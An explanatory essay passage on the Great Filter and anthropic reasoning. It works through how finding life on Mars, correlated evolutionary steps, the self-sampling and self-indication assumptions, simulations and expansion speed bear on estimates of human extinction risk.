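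In September 2025 NASA reported a possible sign of ancient life in a rock that its Perseverance rover had drilled in Jezero Crater. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots of iron minerals that microbes on Earth often help to form. Chemistry without life can also make these minerals, so the find doesn't establish that Mars had life. The sample is still on Mars, and the laboratories that could study it best are on Earth. If such a rock is twice as likely to turn up when life starts easily as when it doesn't, she should raise her 6.25% to 8%. The factor of two is a guess. Even if the rock were confirmed to hold traces of microbes, we would learn little about how often life starts if they were related to those on Earth, because meteorites have carried rock between the two planets and could have carried life with it.

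Bostrom's argument also assumes that learning about one step tells us nothing directly about the others. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested how much this matters. Let $r$ be the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, $s$ the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours, and $q$ the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. With $N$ suitable planets, the chance of silence is

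$$(1-rsq)^N$$

When they made the three chances independent, finding simple life elsewhere always lowered the expected value of $q$, as Bostrom and Hanson had argued. This held whether they treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely or gave equal weight to each order of magnitude down to $10^{-100}$. Finding another civilisation at our level lowered that expected value much further.

The result reversed when Verendel and Häggström made $r$, $s$ and $q$ always equal. They justify this by supposing that some universes might be generally good at producing complexity and others generally bad. Finding life would then suggest that we live in a good one, where later steps are easier too. They consider perfect equality too extreme, but show that a less rigid version can give the same result.

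However, finding life would be only slightly good news. If the three chances are equal and there are $10^{22}$ suitable planets, silence means each chance is probably below about one in 20 million. Finding life would then raise the expected value of $q$ more than a hundredfold, but only from about one in five billion to one in 40 million. The odds might be better if the chances were less strongly correlated. A low $q$ also does not have to mean extinction, because civilisations may survive without becoming visible.

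### Two rules for reasoning from our own existence

So far the calculations have left out the fact that we exist. Bostrom thinks this is right for the question of how easily intelligence evolves, because every observer comes from a planet where it did evolve, whether such planets are common or very rare. Others use a different rule for reasoning from our existence, and think it is strong evidence that such planets are common.

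Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates SIA with an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before you see your number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads under SIA, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. If you then find you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds return to even, because ten people would be in those rooms either way.

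SSA, by contrast, gives even odds before you see the number, since your existence isn't surprising in either case. But everyone has a low number after heads and only one person in a hundred has one after tails, so seeing a low number should make you 99% confident of heads.

The Doomsday argument has this structure. If humanity survives for a very long time, we are among its earliest members, which would be an unusual position. SSA therefore favours a future with few people. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, a blog post, notes that SIA avoids this argument but leads to another when we apply it to the Great Filter.

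### How SIA puts the filter ahead of us

The silence leaves three possibilities: civilisations are rare, common but invisible, or common but self-destroying. If a million times as many civilisations reach our stage when they are common as when they are rare, SIA multiplies the weight of each common possibility by a million. Rarity then falls from 87.5% to almost zero, and the other two possibilities rise to about 50% each.

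*Very Bad News*, a blog post by Hanson, gives a simplified version of Grace's argument with three possible worlds, in which the filter comes before life, before intelligence or before the settlement of space. Many more planets reach our stage in the third world than in the others. We know only that our planet has recently produced intelligence, so under SIA we are probably in the third world, where the filter is still ahead of us.

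The shift can outweigh nearly any starting opinion. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace says that someone who gave only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead would still end up fairly confident that a large part of it does. If the total filter is 22 factors of ten, ten billion times as many civilisations reach our stage when eleven of those factors lie ahead as when only one does. Multiplying one in a billion by ten billion gives odds of ten to one in favour of eleven.

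Grace thought a runaway AI would be too visible to be this filter, so the extra probability from the self-indication assumption (SIA) goes to endings that leave no visible trace and to civilisations that survive quietly.

*SIA won't doom you*, an early reply to Grace's argument, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the Galaxy is. A million civilisations that all reached our stage this century would satisfy SIA just as well as a million spread over the past, but would not yet have had time to build anything we could see. However, there would have to be some reason for them all to arrive at once. If civilisations are common now and appear at anything like a steady rate, many must have reached our stage millions of years ago.

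The usual objection to SIA is that it makes philosophers too sure of physics. In Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" example, two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. Physicists plan a simple experiment to choose between them. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since SIA already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one. Someone who finds this reasoning ridiculous has a good reason to distrust Grace's argument, which has the same form.

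### If we might be simulated

Xu, who wrote his post after interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replies that Grace doesn't apply SIA fully, because the argument assumes that people in our situation live only on young planets. But a civilisation that filled many galaxies could simulate earlier times on computers, and the simulated people might have experiences just like ours.

Suppose that such a civilisation would create, per galaxy, a trillion times as many of these people as all the natural civilisations in a galaxy where they all die young. SIA then favours the world with expansion and simulations by a trillion to one. Even if a reader gives only one chance in a million to simulated people being conscious, the odds are still a million to one. SIA therefore implies that we are probably simulated. In the unsimulated world, enough civilisations must succeed to fill most of the space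 within reach, but this takes only about one success per region, so SIA does not strongly constrain how many others fail.

This removes the argument for a late filter by replacing it with something at least as strange. Xu doesn't endorse SIA, but argues that anyone who applies it to the filter must also apply it to simulations. He prefers Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which asks what choices observers in our position should make.

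SSA gives other answers, which depend heavily on who counts as an observer. If we count only people at our own stage of history, SSA doesn't change the probabilities we gave the three possibilities after taking the silence into account. If we also count everyone who lives later, SSA leads back to the Doomsday argument. The table applies each rule to the same example, still assuming a 20% chance that we destroy ourselves if civilisations are rare. In the second row, a surviving civilisation has a thousand times as many people after our stage as during it.

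| Rule | Common but invisible | Common but self-destroying | Rare | Chance that we destroy ourselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only people at our stage | 6.25% | 6.25% | 87.5% | 24% |
| SSA, counting later people too | 0.03% | 26% | 74% | 99.7% |
| SIA, without simulations | 50% | 50% | Almost 0 | 50% |

The evidence from the sky is the same in all three rows. Grace compares three rules in the abstract of a longer work on the filter, reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), and says that at most one can be correct. Two of the rules reliably raise the estimated risk of human extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters.

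### Survival odds and the speed of expansion

Grace's argument treats the filter as a fixed size and moves part of it into the future. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, applied SIA to Olson's model of expanding bubbles instead. They asked what it implies about $q$, the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand between galaxies, and $v$, the speed at which it could do so as a share of the speed of light. (The ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations in the model of Hanson and colleagues expresses much the same thing as $q$.)

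Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage. SIA favours a high $\gamma$, because it means more observers like us. But if $\gamma q$ is high and the fronts move fast, little empty space is left today where a civilisation like ours could arise. The share still empty is $e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$, where $s$ is a number that comes from the history of the universe. Olson and Ord don't know $\gamma$, so they give every order of magnitude the same weight. Adding up over all the possibilities gives

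$$\int_0^\infty \gamma\, e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\gamma} = \frac{1}{q v^3 s}$$

So whatever we believed about $q$ beforehand, we should divide the probability of each value by that value, then rescale so the total is 1. For the speed $v$, we should divide by $v^3$ instead. Lower values of $q$ or $v$ leave more empty space, which allows more civilisations like ours.

The effect on $q$ can be mild or drastic, depending on prior beliefs. Someone who gave even odds to a 10% and a 90% chance of expanding would become 90% confident in the lower figure, and her overall estimate would fall from 50% to 18%. Someone who gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from one in a million up to certainty would go from about 7% to 0.0014%. Someone already certain of the value would not change her estimate.

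Olson and Ord argue that the same correction applies separately to each independent challenge that every civilisation has to pass, so a low $q$ would not mean only that civilisations prefer to stay at home. If one factor is the chance of surviving and another is the chance that survivors choose to expand, both fall, though not necessarily by the same amount. Someone who gave even odds to a 50% and a 90% chance of survival would lower her average only from 70% to 64%. If she was far less certain about whether survivors expand, most of the drop in $q$ would come from lowering her estimate of that chance.

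The effect on speed is much stronger. With even odds between 10% and 90% of light speed, dividing by the cube makes the slow speed 729 times as likely, so she should be 99.9% sure of it. A survey that finds nobody can undo this, because SIA makes slow speeds likely only by making civilisations common, and common, slow civilisations should be easy to see. If a survey could expect to detect a fraction $F$ of the expanding civilisations whose light has reached us, and finds none, the probability of each speed becomes proportional to

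$$\frac{P(v)}{v^3 + F(1-v^3)}$$

where $P(v)$ is its original probability. If $F$ is 1%, the slow speed is still 98.5% likely. If $F$ is a half, it falls to 63%, and a perfect survey brings it back to 50%. Olson and Ord leave open what $F$ is for the astronomy done so far.

No survey helps us estimate $q$, because the number of visible civilisations depends on the product $\gamma q$. An empty sky fits many civilisations that rarely expand as well as it fits a few that usually do, and SIA still favours there being many. Olson and Ord find only one observation that would reverse the pessimism about $q$, which is humanity's own success in starting to expand. By then it would be too late for the estimate to guide our choices.

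They propose an indirect test. SIA predicts that the greatest practical speed for spacecraft will prove surprisingly low, so Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send probes at a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unforeseen difficulties. If much faster craft turned out to be practical, either SIA or the model of expansion would be in doubt, and the same reasoning would no longer support an extra risk to humanity. But Starshot's success would count only slightly against the argument, because the prediction is about craft that can cross between galaxies, stop and copy themselves, and a tiny probe flying past a nearby star does none of these things.
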